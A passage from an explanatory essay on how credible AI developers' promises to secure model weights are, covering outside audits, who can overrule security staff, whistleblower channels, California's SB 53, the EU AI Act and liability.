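The AI Safety Index has a similar limitation because it grades developers on safety in general. A company can earn a decent grade for testing and openness even if its weights are easy to steal. The grades come from experts convened by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about AI risks. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI had the best overall grade, a C+, while Meta, xAI and DeepSeek each received a D.

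People have also argued about whether Anthropic meets its own standard. In late 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic keeps its weights in data centres belonging to other large technology companies. Habryka reasoned that ASL-3, which was meant to stop corporate spies, should also stop a determined team at one of those companies, and he doubted that it could. Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions.

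Outsiders cannot settle whether developers' security commitments can be believed, because the answer depends on confidential contracts and equipment. But Habryka identifies a real weakness in such commitments. A developer can control its own employees' access fairly well and still depend on the staff of a cloud company, which may be a competitor.

Anthropic's own statements provide another partial check. In October 2024, it published a non-binding plan to remove permanent, high-level access to weights and grant temporary access only with a colleague's approval. In 2026, the improvements it reported still included reducing the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. Anthropic may have mostly finished the work on weights long before, or the remaining accounts may have had access to customer data rather than weights. If the plan had been binding and had a published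 deadline, outsiders could have asked Anthropic which explanation was correct.

### What would make promises firmer

Outsiders cannot see inside a developer, and independent audits would help most with this problem. OpenAI promises regular outside audits of its security controls and public summaries of the main findings. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover how well they worked. For example, the review could confirm that a report appeared on time without checking whether an employee could steal the model weights.

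Anthropic requires a fuller outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model above the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that readers would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also request one. The reviewers see nearly everything and may publish their disagreements. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. These rules make it less likely that a company will hire the most lenient reviewer, but no reviewer can stop a release.

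An audit of how well a developer protects its model weights should include an attempt to steal the weights, or at least a harmless file protected in the same way. Reading policies and interviewing staff would miss many of the gaps that intruders exploit. The auditor could report publicly which kind of attacker it imitated and whether the theft succeeded, ideally before each major release. A developer that passed might still be vulnerable to a stronger attacker.

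The credibility of a security commitment also depends on who can overrule the people responsible for security. OpenAI's executives appoint the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards, and they can make decisions without it. The board can reverse those decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer normally decide, but the board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already create. This extra check is sensible because a company in a race will be most tempted to use that argument.

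Employees can often spot a broken promise years before an auditor would. Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and updates its board on the reports every quarter. OpenAI also has an internal channel, but the employees who warned executives about monitoring in 2026 say that nothing changed. An internal channel is of limited use when the complaint is about a decision the company's leaders have already made.

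In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). Both accusations could be true. A company needs to punish leaks because they are also a security problem, but someone who reports weak security can hardly avoid discussing sensitive information. A legal right to take the details to a regulator would let employees report a problem without making it public.

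California's SB 53 makes developers' security commitments somewhat easier to believe. It protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report serious dangers to the authorities, and requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. Those developers must also publish how they secure unreleased model weights against theft and tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders, and do what they published. They can be fined for making false statements about this.

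The law makes a voluntary promise binding but lets each developer choose how much to promise. A developer can also change its policy, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with the cost of delaying a major model. Larkfield, in the example above, would still weaken its promise first, and doing so would be legal.

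The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the buildings and equipment that hold them. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to protect weights at least against insiders and against outsiders without state backing. The duty ends once a more capable model is free to download. The Act's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be about $2 billion for a company that earned as much all year as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. That is large enough to change the decision in Larkfield's case if the regulator is likely to discover a violation and willing to impose a heavy fine.

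Companies may respond by promising less where the law applies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. It kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the basis for its safety work, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Separating the documents is reasonable, but it may leave the promises that go beyond the law with less legal force than the rest.

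Liability would make a developer pay for harm that followed a theft, whatever it had promised. As with breaches of customer data, the right penalty may be larger than the victims' losses if competition discourages security. Victims would have to show that the attacker used a stolen copy of a particular developer's model, which could be very hard if several similar models existed. The damage from a major attack could also exceed the developer's assets. Liability therefore suits ordinary breaches better than the theft of a frontier model, for which regulators would need to act before anyone was hurt.

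Developers sometimes object that publishing security details helps attackers. Anthropic says it kept its description of planned controls general for this reason. The objection is right about some information. A list of which systems lack monitoring would help an intruder, and even a failed audit could attract criminals if the developer published it before fixing the problem.

Outsiders can check a developer's security promise without knowing the details of its defences. They mainly need to know which attackers the developer claims to stop, when an independent team last tested that claim and whether the team agreed with it. The developer could give the remaining details to the auditor and the regulator, and publish failures once it had repaired them or after a fixed period. Some defences can also be made public. Anthropic has disclosed that it planned to plant fake model weights as a trap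 for intruders, and a thief who knew this would have reason to suspect every file but still wouldn't know which ones were fake.
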